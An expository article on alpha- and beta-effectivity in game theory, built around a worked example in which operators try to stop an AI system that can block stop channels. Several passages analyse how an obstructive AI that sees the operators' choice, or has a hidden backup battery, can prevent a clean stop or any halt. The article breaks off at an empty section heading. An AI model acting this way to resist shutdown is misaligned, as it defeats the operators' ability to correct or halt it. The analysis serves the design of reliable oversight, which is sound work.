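# Alpha- and beta-effectivity: how the order of moves between humans and AI changes what humans can guarantee

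## What does it mean for a group to be able to force an outcome?

In game theory and social choice theory (the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into a common decision, for instance by voting), effectivity is the power of a group of players to bring the outcome of an interaction into a given set, whatever the remaining players do. A group is alpha-effective for a set of outcomes if it has a single joint action that guarantees an outcome in the set against everything the others might do. It is beta-effective if, for each thing the others might do, it has some joint action that produces an outcome in the set. An alpha-effective group can announce its action in advance and still guarantee such an outcome. A beta-effective group may need a different action for each choice the others could make, so it may have to know their choice before it acts.

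This difference matters for keeping control of an AI system once one side can observe or predict the other. One operator may have a stop command that works against every countermeasure, while another may be able to defeat each countermeasure only if she knows which one the system has chosen. People would ordinarily say that both operators "can stop it", but only the first can count on stopping the system without knowing its choice.

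### Game forms and the stop-channel example

To state exactly what a group can force, we first need to describe who can do what. In *Logic for Social Software*, a doctoral thesis on the formal analysis of voting and other social procedures, Pauly (2001) does this with a game form, which consists of a finite set of players, a set of actions for each player, a set of outcomes, and a function that assigns one outcome to every combination of actions. A game form becomes a game in the usual sense once each player also has a ranking of the outcomes. Pauly leaves out the rankings because the thesis is about what players can do, not what they should or will do.

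A guarantee that follows from the game form alone is convenient for controlling AI because nobody has to know the AI's preferences. It holds whether the AI resists, is indifferent or malfunctions. It can be too pessimistic, since it treats an AI that would never interfere as if it might. The guarantee fails if the AI can do something that the list of actions omits.

A coalition is any set of players who choose their actions jointly. The coalitions of interest here are mostly the humans, however many there are, and the AI.

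Suppose a team of operators wants to be able to halt a running AI system. They can send a stop command through channel 1, send it through channel 2, or cut the power (P). The AI can block channel 1 or channel 2, but not both at once, and it cannot touch the power supply. A command sent through the open channel halts the system cleanly (s), while one sent through the blocked channel leaves it running (r). Cutting the power always halts the system but does damage (d), for example to the data in its memory.

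| Humans' action | AI blocks channel 1 | AI blocks channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop channel 1 | r | s |
| Stop channel 2 | s | r |
| P (cut the power) | d | d |

Without its bottom row, this game is matching pennies, in which two players each lay down a coin and one wins if the faces match, the other if they differ. Pauly uses it as an example of a game in which neither player has a winning strategy. The power switch gives the humans a way to avoid this situation, but using it has a drawback.

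### Reading the table by rows and by columns

The rows show what the humans are alpha-effective for. Each row is one thing the humans can do, and its entries are the possible outcomes. Channel 1 leads to r or s, channel 2 leads to s or r, and P leads to d. So the humans are alpha-effective for {d}, because P produces d against either block, and for {s, r}, because a command through either channel ends in one of those two outcomes. They are also alpha-effective for every set that contains one of these, such as {s, d}, so it is enough to list the smallest sets. Forcing {s, r} only rules out damage, and the system may well go on running. The humans are not alpha-effective for {s}, the set they would really like, because no row consists of s alone.

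The columns show beta-effectivity. If the AI blocks channel 1, the humans can still get s (through channel 2), r (through channel 1) or d (through P). If it blocks channel 2, they can still get s (through channel 1), r (through channel 2) or d (through P). Whichever channel the AI blocks, the humans can respond with a move that produces any one of these outcomes, so their smallest beta sets are {s}, {r} and {d}.

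Alpha-effectivity always implies beta-effectivity, because a coalition with an action that works against everything the others might do can use it in reply to whatever they do. In this example, the converse fails for {s} and {r}. A set is contested if a coalition is beta-effective but not alpha-effective for it, and {s} is the contested set that matters here. Humans can guarantee a clean stop if they know which channel the AI has blocked when they choose, but not if they must choose without knowing or if the AI sees their choice before it blocks a channel.

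In symbols, let C be a coalition, let c stand for a joint action of its members and b for a joint action of everybody else, and let o(c, b) be the resulting outcome. For a set of outcomes X, the two definitions are:

- C is alpha-effective for X if ∃c ∀b: o(c, b) ∈ X (there is a c such that, for every b, the outcome lies in X).
- C is beta-effective for X if ∀b ∃c: o(c, b) ∈ X (for every b there is a c such that the outcome lies in X).

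Only the order of the quantifiers differs. ∃c ∀b requires a single c that works against every b, while ∀b ∃c lets c depend on b.

That variation can itself become a strategy. Kroupa and Teheux (2014), in *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power*, compare two game forms. In one, two players choose simultaneously. In the other, player 2 observes player 1's action before choosing, so a strategy for player 2 is a function that assigns a reply to each possible action of player 1. If the humans are player 2, they have two blocks to answer and three possible answers to each, which gives them nine such functions, or contingent plans. One of these plans, "channel 2 if the AI blocks 1, channel 1 if the AI blocks 2", yields s in both cases, so the humans are alpha-effective for {s} in this sequential game form.

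In general, a coalition is beta-effective for X in the simultaneous form exactly when it is alpha-effective for X in the form where it sees the others' actions before choosing its own. A coalition that is beta-effective for X can therefore guarantee an outcome in X if it has this information, but without it, beta-effectivity for a contested set does not guarantee an outcome in that set.

Both definitions can also be stated numerically. An outcome scores 1 if it lies in X and 0 otherwise. C is alpha-effective for X if the maximum over c of the minimum score over b is 1, and beta-effective if the minimum over b of the maximum score over c is 1. For X = {s}, the lowest score in each row is 0, so the maximum of these is 0 and C is not alpha-effective. The highest score in each column is 1, so the minimum of these is 1 and C is beta-effective.

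Kroupa and Teheux also allow scores between 0 and 1, and define the degree to which a coalition is effective as the max-min value. If a clean stop scores 1, a stop with damage scores ½ and continued running scores 0, the humans are effective to degree ½, which they guarantee by cutting the power. The min-max value is 1.

### The effectivity function

An effectivity function records, for each coalition, all the sets of outcomes for which it is effective. For the stop-channel example the smallest sets are these:

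| Coalition | Smallest alpha sets | Smallest beta sets |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | {d}, {s, r} | {s}, {r}, {d} |
| AI | {s, r, d} | {s, d}, {r, d} |
| Humans and AI together | {s}, {r}, {d} | {s}, {r}, {d} |
| Nobody (the empty coalition) | {s, r, d} | {s, r, d} |

On its own, the AI can force only the trivial result that one of the three outcomes occurs. If it sees the humans' choice first, it can keep the outcome within {r, d} by blocking whichever channel they use, though it has to accept d if they cut the power. It could instead keep the outcome within {s, d} by always leaving open the channel they use. The table doesn't depend on preferences, so an AI that cooperates and an AI that obstructs have the same row.

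A coalition is beta-effective for a set of outcomes exactly when the remaining players are not alpha-effective for its complement, the outcomes outside the set. This is because the coalition fails only if the others have a single action that keeps the outcome out of the set whatever the coalition does in response. Pauly calls the function obtained from an effectivity function in this way its "dual". We can use the dual to work out what humans could force if they knew the AI's action, by working out what the AI can force without knowing theirs.

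The alpha powers of opposing sides never conflict. If the humans could force X and the AI could force the complement of X, both could act at once, and the outcome would have to lie both inside and outside X. Beta powers can conflict, as they do here, where the humans are beta-effective for {s} and the AI is beta-effective for {r, d}. Whichever side moves second can get an outcome in its set, so a list of beta powers is no use for planning until we know which side moves second.

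The collision also shows up in a theorem. Pauly asked which effectivity functions can arise as the alpha powers in some game form, and gave conditions:

- No coalition is effective for the empty set.
- Every coalition is effective for the set of all outcomes.
- All players together are effective for any set whose complement is not already certain.
- Two coalitions without common members can pool their powers: if one can force X and the other Y, then together they can force the outcomes that X and Y share.

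His definition of an effectivity function also requires that a group effective for a set of outcomes be effective for every larger set containing it. Kroupa and Teheux report that Goranko and colleagues later found a gap in this result when there are infinitely many outcomes, and closed it by adding a requirement on the empty coalition. Among the sets that are certain to contain the outcome, there must be a smallest one. Such a set always exists when there are finitely many outcomes.

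The alpha column of the table meets all the conditions. The beta column fails the pooling condition, because {s} and {r, d} have no outcome in common. Therefore, no game form has the beta column as its list of alpha powers, which corresponds formally to the fact that two sides cannot both move second.

With three or more players, who is in the coalition matters as well as timing. Pauly gives an example in which player 1 chooses left or right, player 2 has three actions and player 3 has two. The outcome s2 results whenever player 1 chooses left and player 2 chooses middle, or player 1 chooses right and player 2 chooses left, regardless of what player 3 does. Alone, player 2 is beta- but not alpha-effective for {s2}, since the action that produces s2 depends on player 1's choice. Players 1 and 2 together are alpha-effective for it because they can agree that player 1 will choose right and player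 2 will choose left, without having to observe anyone's move first.

### Where the two notions come from

Game theorists compared the two orders of play before they had the terms alpha- and beta-effectivity. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern analyzed the two-person zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, through two auxiliary games. In one, player 1 chooses first and player 2 replies knowing that choice. In the other, the roles are reversed. Player 1 can secure the max-min value by moving first and the min-max value, which is never smaller, by moving second.

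Alpha and beta came out of the study of coalitions whose members cannot pay each other. In the classical theory, members can pay each other, so a single number is enough to express what a coalition can obtain. Without such side payments, one needs a set of payoff vectors, which are lists with one payoff for each player, and it is no longer obvious what it means for a coalition to be able to achieve one of them. According to *Bezalel Peleg*, a survey of Peleg's work by Peters and Sudhölter (2012), Aumann and Peleg (1960) explicitly formulated both notions in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments*. Alpha describes what a coalition can attain by itself, and beta describes what others cannot keep it from attaining.

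*The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (Aumann, 1961) later gave the proofs and credited Peleg with jointly developing the basic ideas. (The core is the set of outcomes that no coalition both wants to replace and can replace.) Its definitions differ from the modern ones in two ways. First, they concern payoffs, so a coalition is effective for a payoff vector if each member gets at least the amount the vector lists for them. Second, players may choose by lottery, with coalition members coordinating their draws, so the payoffs are expected payoffs.

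A footnote describes the difference between alpha and beta as the difference between a max-min and a min-max, and adds that the two coincide in two-person games, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. The stop-channel example has two players and still has a contested set. This is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem concerns averages over the draws of a lottery and the humans in the example want a guarantee about the outcome that actually occurs.

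Because of that theorem, Aumann needed a third player to separate the two notions. Players 1 and 2 form a coalition with two joint actions, and player 3 also has two actions. If both sides choose their first action, players 1 and 2 receive 1 and −1. If both choose their second, they receive −1 and 1. Otherwise, each receives 0. The coalition wants at least 0 for each member, and it is beta-effective for this goal because it can respond to whatever player 3 does. If it knows that player 3 will take the first action, it takes its second, and vice versa, so both members get 0. If player 3 uses a lottery and the coalition knows the odds, it can choose odds of its own that make each member's expected gains and losses cancel.

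The coalition of players 1 and 2 is not alpha-effective, even if it uses a lottery to choose its joint action. Giving the first joint action any positive probability hurts player 2 when player 3 plays his first action, and giving the second joint action any positive probability hurts player 1 when player 3 plays his second.

Aumann conceded that alpha-effectiveness looks more straightforward, but thought that beta-effectiveness might eventually prove more significant because of its role in repeated games. If the same players meet over and over without end, a coalition that breaks away from an arrangement must expect the others to retaliate, but it can adapt once it sees how they do so. The arrangement is therefore safe only if the others can retaliate in a way that works against every adaptation, meaning that the coalition is not beta-effective for something better. He reported that the core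 defined by beta-effectiveness contains exactly the payoffs of the endlessly repeated game's strong equilibria, which are the equilibria from which no coalition would want to deviate.

Social choice theory then dropped payoffs. In *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory*, Moulin and Peleg (1982) described a committee by a relation between coalitions and sets of outcomes. The relation holds when the coalition can force the final outcome into the set. They studied the relations for which the core is nonempty whatever the members prefer.

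The same tool describes personal rights, as in an older example that Pauly retells. Angelina may marry Edwin, marry the judge or stay single, and nobody marries against their will. She can force the outcome in which she stays single. Edwin alone can only prevent their marriage. Together they can force their marriage or her staying single, but not her marriage to the judge. In this example alpha and beta agree for every coalition, so it makes no difference who declares their intentions first.

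*Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (Pauly, 1999) took alpha-effectivity from social choice theory and proposed a formal language for reasoning about it. *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (Pauly, 2002) named the system Coalition Logic and gave it a complete set of axioms. Its main formula, [C]φ, means that coalition C can guarantee, in the alpha sense, an outcome in which the statement φ is true. Pauly's 2001 thesis mentions beta-effectivity as a related, weaker notion, but the language has no separate symbol for it.

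## What do humans lose when the AI sees their choice before it acts?

What humans lose depends on how they were choosing before, but they keep their alpha powers. Alpha-effectivity requires an action that works whatever the AI does, including whatever it would do if it had seen the action and set out to defeat it. In the stop-channel example, cutting the power halts the system whether or not the AI saw an operator reach for the switch before choosing its block.

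*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Dependent Strategies* (Newman, Gerding and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which players move in a given order and each sees the actions of those before. When a coalition moves first and everyone else replies, the sets of outcomes it can force are exactly its alpha sets. So if the AI sees the humans' choice before it acts, the humans keep their alpha powers and can lose only the powers they had beyond those.

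### What the humans could do before

Suppose the operators used to see which channel the AI had blocked before they sent their command. If the AI now sees their command before it chooses which channel to block, the operators have only alpha power instead of beta power, and they can no longer guarantee a clean stop.

If the operators and the AI instead chose at the same time, and the operators always used channel 1, the AI might still block that channel. The operators would therefore have no guarantee of a clean stop to lose if the AI began to see their choice before acting.

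Operators who toss a coin to choose between the two channels, and keep the result secret, get a clean stop with probability ½ whichever channel the AI blocks. An obstructive AI that sees the result reduces this probability to zero. The drop is larger with more channels. If there are a hundred and the AI can block only one, a hidden random choice gets through with probability 0.99, but the AI can always block a choice it sees.

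Operators who lose no guarantee may still notice a big difference in practice. If the AI used to block channel 2 out of habit, every command through channel 1 worked, and the operators may have a long record of successful stops. That record depended on the AI's habit, so it is no evidence about an AI that sees the command before it acts. The change can also help the operators, because an AI built to cooperate can see which channel they are using and leave it open. Neither case affects what the operators can guarantee, because a guarantee has to hold against every possible behaviour of the AI.

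### Why the loss consists of the contested sets

Humans who used to move second can lose the most, because they go from beta-effectivity to alpha-effectivity. This change can only shrink the list of outcome sets they can guarantee, because an action that works against everything the AI might do also works as a reply. Newman and colleagues prove more generally that a coalition keeps all its powers if each member still sees every outsider's action that she saw before.

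The humans are beta-effective for X exactly when the AI is not alpha-effective for the complement of X. This duality determines which sets the humans lose. The proof negates the definition of beta-effectivity and moves the negation past the quantifiers.

- The humans are not beta-effective for X.
- Equivalently, it is false that ∀b ∃c: o(c, b) ∈ X.
- Equivalently, ∃b ∀c: o(c, b) ∉ X.
- Equivalently, the AI has an action b that puts the outcome in the complement of X whatever the humans do, which makes it alpha-effective for the complement.

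Since the top and bottom lines are equivalent, so are their negations, and that is the claim.

If we exchange the roles, the same argument shows that the AI is beta-effective for the complement of X exactly when the humans are not alpha-effective for X. That leaves three possibilities for any set X:

- The humans are alpha-effective for X, and can get an outcome in X in either order.
- The AI is alpha-effective for the complement, and can keep the outcome out of X in either order.
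- Neither holds. Then each side is beta-effective for its own goal, X is contested, and whichever side moves second can get its way.

When the humans move first instead of second, they therefore lose only the ability to guarantee an outcome in a contested set. For each such set, the AI gains the power to force an outcome outside it.

The stop-channel example has seven non-empty sets of outcomes. Humans can force all seven if they move second, but only five if they move first: {d}, {s, r}, {s, d}, {r, d} and {s, r, d}. They lose {s}, the clean stop, and {r}, continued running. An AI that moves second can force the complements of these two sets, {r, d} and {s, d}, as well as the trivial {s, r, d}. It can therefore always prevent a clean stop by forcing {r, d}.

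| Order of moves | Sets the humans can force | Sets the AI can force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans second | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Both at once | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| AI second | 5 | 3 | 8 |

Three outcomes have eight subsets, counting the empty one, and for each subset we can ask whether the outcome will lie in it. Newman and colleagues point out that under any fixed order, exactly one side can guarantee the answer it wants, so the two sides' powers add up to eight. When both sides choose at once, there are two subsets for which neither side can do this. If the AI then starts to observe the humans' choice, the humans still have five powers, but the AI's rise from one to three. The operators who always used channel 1 are in this position, since they lose no guarantees while the AI gains two.

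*An Existence Theorem of Nash Equilibrium in Coq and Isabelle* (2017), a work of computer-checked game theory, gives a test for contested sets in two-player game forms. A form is determined, meaning that it has no contested sets, exactly when for every set of outcomes either player 1 can enforce the set or player 2 can enforce its complement. A weaker condition, that at least one player can enforce either the set or its complement, is not enough. In the stop-channel example, {s} meets the weaker condition because the humans can force its complement, {r, d}, by cutting the power, but this doesn't help humans who want {s}. The test has to check whether the humans can force the set they want and whether the AI can force its complement.

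### How much a lost set matters

Counting the sets doesn't show how much each one matters to the operators. Without {r}, they can no longer guarantee that a stop command fails, which they are unlikely to want. Without {s}, they can no longer guarantee a clean stop. They can still guarantee {s, d}, meaning that the system halts, either cleanly or with damage. Operators who don't mind the damage lose nothing they care about when the AI sees their choice. But if the damage would wipe out weeks of work, they may hesitate to use the only guarantee they have left.

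The AI needs to see very little to have this effect. In an example from Newman and colleagues, player b wins by matching player a's choice, and the actions of a third player, c, make no difference. Player b can't force a win if all three choose at once, but can if b moves after seeing a's choice, even without seeing c's. In the stop-channel example, an obstructive AI only has to know whether a command uses channel 1 or channel 2, which is one bit of information. With a hundred channels, it would need seven bits. If the channel number leaks, the AI can prevent a clean stop even when the operators conceal everything else about the decision, including their reasons and identities.

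An analysis that assumes simultaneous moves may not show what the AI gains by seeing the human's choice first. *Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes two cases in which a coalition cannot force a statement to be true. In adverse determination, the coalition can force the statement to be false. In full inability, it can force neither outcome, as in matching pennies, where neither player can guarantee a match or a mismatch. In the stop-channel example, the AI is fully unable with respect to a clean stop when both sides choose at once. If it sees the command first, it has the same actions available, but the added information lets it guarantee that no clean stop occurs, which is adverse determination.

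Wang suggests that designers of containment systems might require an AI to be fully unable to determine critical safety variables. They would have to check this under the order of moves they expect, since the AI in the example passes in one order and fails in another with the same actions. The requirement also seems too strong in some cases. If a sandbox makes a breach impossible, every coalition counts as able to ensure that no breach happens, so an AI in a perfect sandbox would fail the test. For the stop command, a one-sided requirement is enough, namely that the AI cannot force the absence of a clean stop. By the duality, the humans must then be beta-effective for {s} if they move second, and alpha-effective for it if the AI does.

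### How the gap grows with the number of options

Two channels and a power switch produce only two contested sets. Suppose instead that each side has n actions, with the humans choosing a row of the table and the AI choosing a column. For any set X of outcomes that the humans want, a cell contains 1 if its outcome is in X and 0 otherwise. The humans can force X if some row contains only 1s, and the AI can force the complement of X if some column contains only 0s. Both can't be true at once, because the row and the column share a cell. X is contested if no such row or column exists.

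We can now count tables. This is a calculation about all possible tables of a given size, and not a finding about actual AI systems. There are 2ⁿ ways to fill a row, and all but one of them contain a 0. So (2ⁿ − 1)ⁿ tables have no row of 1s, which leaves this many that the humans can force:

2^(n²) − (2ⁿ − 1)ⁿ

The AI can force equally many, since columns of 0s are as common as rows of 1s. Subtracting both from the total gives the number of contested tables:

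2(2ⁿ − 1)ⁿ − 2^(n²)

| Actions per side | All tables | Humans can force X | AI can force the complement | Contested | Contested share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 512 | 169 | 169 | 174 | 34.0% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 14,911 | 14,911 | 35,714 | 54.5% |
| 5 | 33,554,432 | 4,925,281 | 4,925,281 | 23,703,870 | 70.6% |

The OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, also lists 7, 169, 14,911 and 4,925,281 in its entry *(0,1)-matrices by 1-width*, as the numbers of square tables with at least one row of 0s. Swapping the 0s and 1s in those tables gives the tables that the humans can force. Both contested tables of size two are versions of matching pennies, where the humans win one by matching the AI's choice and the other by differing from it.

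Dividing by the total number of tables gives the contested share, 2(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ⁿ − 1. It is about 98 percent for ten actions per side and tends to 1 as n grows, since it is never less than 1 − n/2ⁿ⁻¹. The share grows because a new row gives the humans only one more chance at a row of 1s, while a new column adds a cell to every row and so halves each row's chance, making a row of 1s less likely overall.

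The count can also be interpreted without probability. If every combination of actions leads to a different outcome, each table corresponds to exactly one set of outcomes, so the numbers describe what humans can force in a single game form. With three actions per side, humans can force 343 of the 512 sets if they move second and 169 if they move first. With ten actions per side, they can force about 99 percent of the sets if they move second and about 1 percent if they move first.

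All this assumes that both sides have the same number of actions. If the humans have five and the AI has a hundred, the AI can force the complement in about 96 percent of tables, whether it moves first or second, because usually at least one column contains only 0s. Seeing the humans' choice would therefore add little. This advantage shrinks quickly as the humans get more actions. With ten human actions against a hundred, about 91 percent of tables are contested again.

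### Why real situations are not random tables

Counting every table once amounts to filling each cell by a separate toss of a fair coin, but in real tables the cells in a row often have a common cause. The power switch, for example, halts the system against both blocks because the AI can't touch the power supply. A common cause can also favour the AI. If both channels fed into one receiver and the AI could switch it off, that single action would defeat a command through either channel. Common causes of either kind make the set less likely to be contested than the count suggests.

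Raising the success rate of the humans' actions above that of a fair coin helps only up to a point. Suppose each cell is a 1 with probability 0.9, independently of the others. With ten actions per side, the humans can force X in almost 99 percent of cases, and only a little over 1 percent are contested. With a hundred actions per side, more than 99 percent are contested, because very few rows have a 1 in all hundred columns. To keep a guarantee as the list of countermeasures grows, humans need an action that works for a reason none of the countermeasures affects, rather than one that merely has a high success rate.

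The number of options is also easy to overstate. Ten wordings of a stop command sent through the same channel make ten identical rows, which guarantee the humans no more than one row would. The tables also aren't random, because engineers look for rows without a 0 and add one if they can. The power switch was presumably added for this reason.

A table can also be wrong about what the AI can do. Suppose the system has a backup battery that the table left out, and the AI can either switch to it or block a channel, but not both. The corrected table has an extra column, in which both channels produce a clean stop and cutting the power leaves the system running. Operators who see what the AI has done can still always stop the system cleanly by using an open channel. But if the AI sees their choice first, it can block whichever channel they use, or switch to the battery if they cut the power. The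 operators can then no longer guarantee that the system halts at all. They could force {s, d} in either order before, but now it is contested.

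## When does the order of moves make no difference?

The order of moves makes no difference to what anyone can guarantee in a game form with no contested sets, because only those sets depend on who moves second. Suppose an operator and an AI system must choose one of three maintenance schedules, a, b or c. Each strikes out one schedule, and the remaining one takes effect. If both strike out the same schedule, the alphabetically first of the other two takes effect.

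| Operator's action | AI strikes out a | AI strikes out b | AI strikes out c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike out a | b | c | b |
| Strike out b | c | a | a |
| Strike out c | b | a | a |

Whether or not she sees the AI's choice first, the operator can rule out any one schedule but can't force a particular one. If she wants a, for example, the AI can strike it out whether it moves first or second. The AI is in the same position, so each side can force four sets (the three pairs and the set of all schedules), which together settle all eight subsets. Gurvich (2017) discusses voting by veto more generally in *Generalizing Gale's theorem on backward induction and domination of strategies*. Such a procedure has no contested sets when the voters together have exactly one fewer veto than there are candidates.

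### Maximal effectivity functions

An effectivity function is maximal if, for every coalition and every set of outcomes X, either the coalition can force X or the remaining players can force the complement of X. If a game form's alpha-effectivity function is maximal, alpha- and beta-effectivity coincide. Suppose a coalition is beta-effective for X. By the duality between the two notions, the remaining players are not alpha-effective for the complement of X, so by maximality the coalition is alpha-effective for X. Conversely, alpha-effectivity always implies beta-effectivity.

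The converse also holds, because X is contested if neither side can force what it wants. So a game form is maximal exactly when it has no contested sets.

Newman and colleagues extend this to any number of players and any fixed order of moves, including orders in which members of different coalitions alternate. According to their Proposition 13, if the alpha powers are maximal, every order gives every coalition exactly its alpha powers. The proof has two steps:

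- A coalition that can force X when it moves before everyone else can also force X in any other order, because its members then see at least as much as before. No order takes away an alpha power.
- If a coalition is not alpha-effective for X, maximality implies that the others can force the complement of X. By the first step they can do so in every order, so the coalition can't force X in any of them. No order adds a power.

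The order can still affect which outcome the players reach. Suppose the operator ranks the schedules a, b, c from best to worst, and the AI ranks them b, a, c. If the operator moves first, she strikes out b. The AI then strikes out c, because it ranks a above c, and the operator gets a, her favourite. If the AI moves first, it strikes out a, the operator strikes out c, and the result is b. Moving first helps in both cases, but only because the other side acts on its ranking. If the operator strikes out b and the AI then malfunctions, it might strike out a and leave her with c.

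### Games in which players take turns

A finite game has no contested sets if the players move one at a time and see every earlier move. The proof uses backward induction, a method that Gurvich credits to David Gale and Harold Kuhn. Choose any set X that the humans want, and mark each final position H if its outcome lies in X and A if it doesn't. Then work back towards the start:

- Where the humans are to move, mark the position H if at least one move leads to an H, and A otherwise.
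- Where the AI is to move, mark the position A if at least one move leads to an A, and H otherwise.

Because the game is finite, the starting position eventually gets a mark. If the mark is H, the humans can always move to another H position on their turn, and the AI has no move that leaves the H positions, so the humans can force an outcome in X. If the mark is A, the AI can force an outcome outside X in the same way. The argument works for every X, and for every coalition if we treat its members as the humans and everyone else as the AI.

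In the stop-channel example, suppose the AI blocks a channel first and the operators see which one. For X = {s}, both positions after the block get an H because one channel is open in each, so the start gets an H too. If the operators move first, the AI can block whichever channel they use for a command, and cutting the power leads to d. All three positions after the operators' move therefore get an A, and so does the start. Each version is maximal, but the operators can guarantee a clean stop only when the AI moves first.

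Proposition 13 applies to the table in which each row and column is a complete contingent plan for a game whose turns are already fixed. For such a table, it makes no difference which side reveals its plan first. The proposition therefore doesn't mean that we can swap the turns in the game itself without changing anyone's powers.

Backward induction doesn't work when both sides choose at the same time. To get a clean stop, the operators would have to use the channel the AI hasn't blocked, but they can't tell the position where it has blocked channel 1 from the one where it has blocked channel 2.

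Backward induction also needs a change if the game can return to an earlier position, for example because the operators can retry a failed command without limit. Gurvich and Naumova (2022), in *On Nash-Solvability of Finite Two-Person Tight Vector Game Forms*, describe a version for two players whose moves depend only on the current position. When the players can go round a group of positions forever, this version marks the positions in the group once every way out of it has a mark. If going round forever counts as a failure to stop the system, which is the result the AI wants, a position in the group gets an H if the humans can force the game out of the group to an H, and an A otherwise. The AI can therefore win by keeping the game going. Every position still gets one mark, so there are still no contested sets.

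Taking turns is sufficient for maximality but not necessary, as the schedules show. Gurvich proves that a game form comes from a finite turn-taking game with full information exactly when it is maximal and "rectangular". A two-player form is rectangular if, whenever two combinations of actions lead to the same outcome, combining one player's action from the first with the other player's action from the second also leads to that outcome. The schedule table isn't rectangular, because schedule b results if the operator strikes out a and the AI strikes out c, or if the operator strikes out c and the AI strikes out a, but not if both strike out c.

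Long games with simultaneous moves can also be free of contested sets. Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2021), in *From Local to Global Determinacy in Concurrent Graph Games*, study games that move from state to state. At each state, a table gives the next state for every pair of actions the two players can choose. If none of these tables has a contested set and the game involves no chance, one player has a winning strategy in the whole game, for a very broad class of goals. The designer of a long oversight procedure could therefore check it one step at a time. A step with a contested set deserves a closer look, but it may not affect the final result, for instance if every branch after it leads to the same outcome.

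### Tight game forms and Nash equilibria

In work on two-player games, a maximal game form is usually called "tight". A table is tight if every set of outcomes that includes at least one outcome from each column also includes all the outcomes of some row. The row player is beta-effective for a set if it includes an outcome from each column, and alpha-effective for it if it includes a whole row. Tightness therefore means that beta-effectivity implies alpha-effectivity.

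Vladimir Gurvich proved in 1975 that a finite two-player game form is tight if and only if it has a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies for all possible payoffs of the two players. *Computing lexicographically safe Nash equilibria in finite two-person games* (Gurvich and Naumova, 2021) states the theorem in this form. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player would gain by changing only their own action, and "pure" means that neither chooses by lottery. Jack Edmonds and Delbert Fulkerson had already proved the zero-sum case in 1970. Gurvich's theorem also covers an AI whose goals partly overlap with those of the humans.

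A contested set X rules out an equilibrium for some payoffs. Suppose the humans want an outcome in X and the AI wants one outside it. Whatever the two sides do, one of them doesn't get what it wants, and that side would gain by changing its action, because each side is beta-effective for its goal. In the stop-channel example with X = {s}, the operators would switch channels whenever their command failed, and the AI would switch its block whenever the command worked.

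*An Existence Theorem of Nash Equilibrium in Coq and Isabelle* gives a short proof of the other direction. For simplicity, we assume that neither side is indifferent between any two outcomes.

1. The humans compare two sets by the worst outcome that belongs to only one of them, and prefer the set without it. Let M be the best set they can force by this standard, and let m be the AI's favourite outcome in M.
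2. Remove m from M and add every outcome that the humans prefer to m. The resulting set, M′, is better than M, so the humans can't force it.
3. Since the form is tight, the AI can force the complement of M′.
4. Let the humans take an action that forces M and the AI one that forces the complement of M′. The only outcome in both sets is m, so m results.
5. The AI can't gain by changing its action, because m is its favourite in M. The humans can't gain either, because the AI's action rules out everything they prefer to m.

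With the rankings from the schedule example, M is {a, b} and m is b. The operator strikes out c and the AI strikes out a. Exchanging the roles in the proof gives a second equilibrium, in which schedule a takes effect. Gurvich and Naumova show that the two equilibria obtained this way always agree when the players' interests are opposed, but can differ otherwise. A form without contested sets may therefore have more than one stable result.

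The theorem doesn't extend to three players. *A three-person deterministic graphical game without Nash equilibria* (2016) presents a tight three-player form that has no pure equilibrium for some payoffs. It also reports that some three-player forms that aren't tight have an equilibrium for all payoffs. Proposition 13 still holds for three or more players, because it concerns what coalitions can force and assumes nothing about what anyone wants.

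*More on discrete convexity* (2023) reports that the smallest tables that aren't tight have two rows and two columns, with no outcome repeated in any row or column. There are three of them up to relabelling, including matching pennies. Every larger table that isn't tight contains one of these three as a block, so a table without such a block is tight and has no contested sets.

A table that does contain such a block can still be tight. In the schedule example, the first two rows and columns form one, with b and c in the first row and c and a in the second. We therefore sometimes have to examine the whole table to tell whether it is tight. Gurvich and Naumova note that no known method is guaranteed to do this in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size. They also note that a table in which every combination of actions has its own outcome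 is never tight if both sides have at least two actions. A sufficiently detailed description of what happens will therefore always contain contested sets, though people may not care about any of them.

### Why both sides cannot have their beta powers at once

The beta powers in the original stop-channel example conflict, since the operators' set {s} and the AI's set {r, d} have no outcome in common. The operators' rule is "use the open channel", and the AI's is "block the channel in use". No pair of actions satisfies both rules. The pooling condition that fails here is called superadditivity.

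Pauly calls an effectivity function "playable" if it is superadditive and meets four further conditions. Baston and Capretta, in *Game Forms for Coalition Effectivity Functions*, list all five in compact form:

| Condition | What it requires | Alpha | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome monotonicity | A coalition that can force X can force every larger set | Always | Always |
| Liveness | No coalition can force the empty set | Always | Always |
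| Safety | Every coalition can force the set of all outcomes | Always | Always |
| N-maximality | All players together can force X unless the outcome is certain to lie outside X | Always | Always |
| Superadditivity | Coalitions without common members can combine what they force | Always | Only if there are no contested sets |

N-maximality is much weaker than maximality because it concerns only the coalition of all players and the empty coalition. The last entry in the table holds for any game form. If X is contested, one side is beta-effective for X and the other for the complement of X, so superadditivity would let the two sides together force the empty set, which liveness rules out. If no set is contested, the beta powers are the same as the alpha powers. So a list of beta powers is playable only if it is also the list of alpha powers.

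This explains why Pauly's representation theorem, which shows that the playable functions are exactly the lists of powers that game forms produce, is about alpha-effectivity. One half of the proof only checks that alpha powers meet the five conditions. The other half builds a game form from a playable function, and Baston and Capretta sketch a simpler way to do this than Pauly's. Each player names a coalition to join, a set of outcomes that this coalition can force, one outcome in that set, and a number. A coalition forms if all its members name it and agree on the set. The final outcome must lie in the set of every coalition that forms. The sum of the numbers selects a player, and the outcome that player named results if it meets this requirement. Otherwise, a fixed rule picks an outcome that does.

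Superadditivity and liveness ensure that the sets named by the coalitions that form have an outcome in common. With the beta powers from the stop-channel example, the humans could name {s} and the AI could name {r, d}. These sets have no outcome in common, so no outcome could be assigned.

### The correction for infinitely many outcomes

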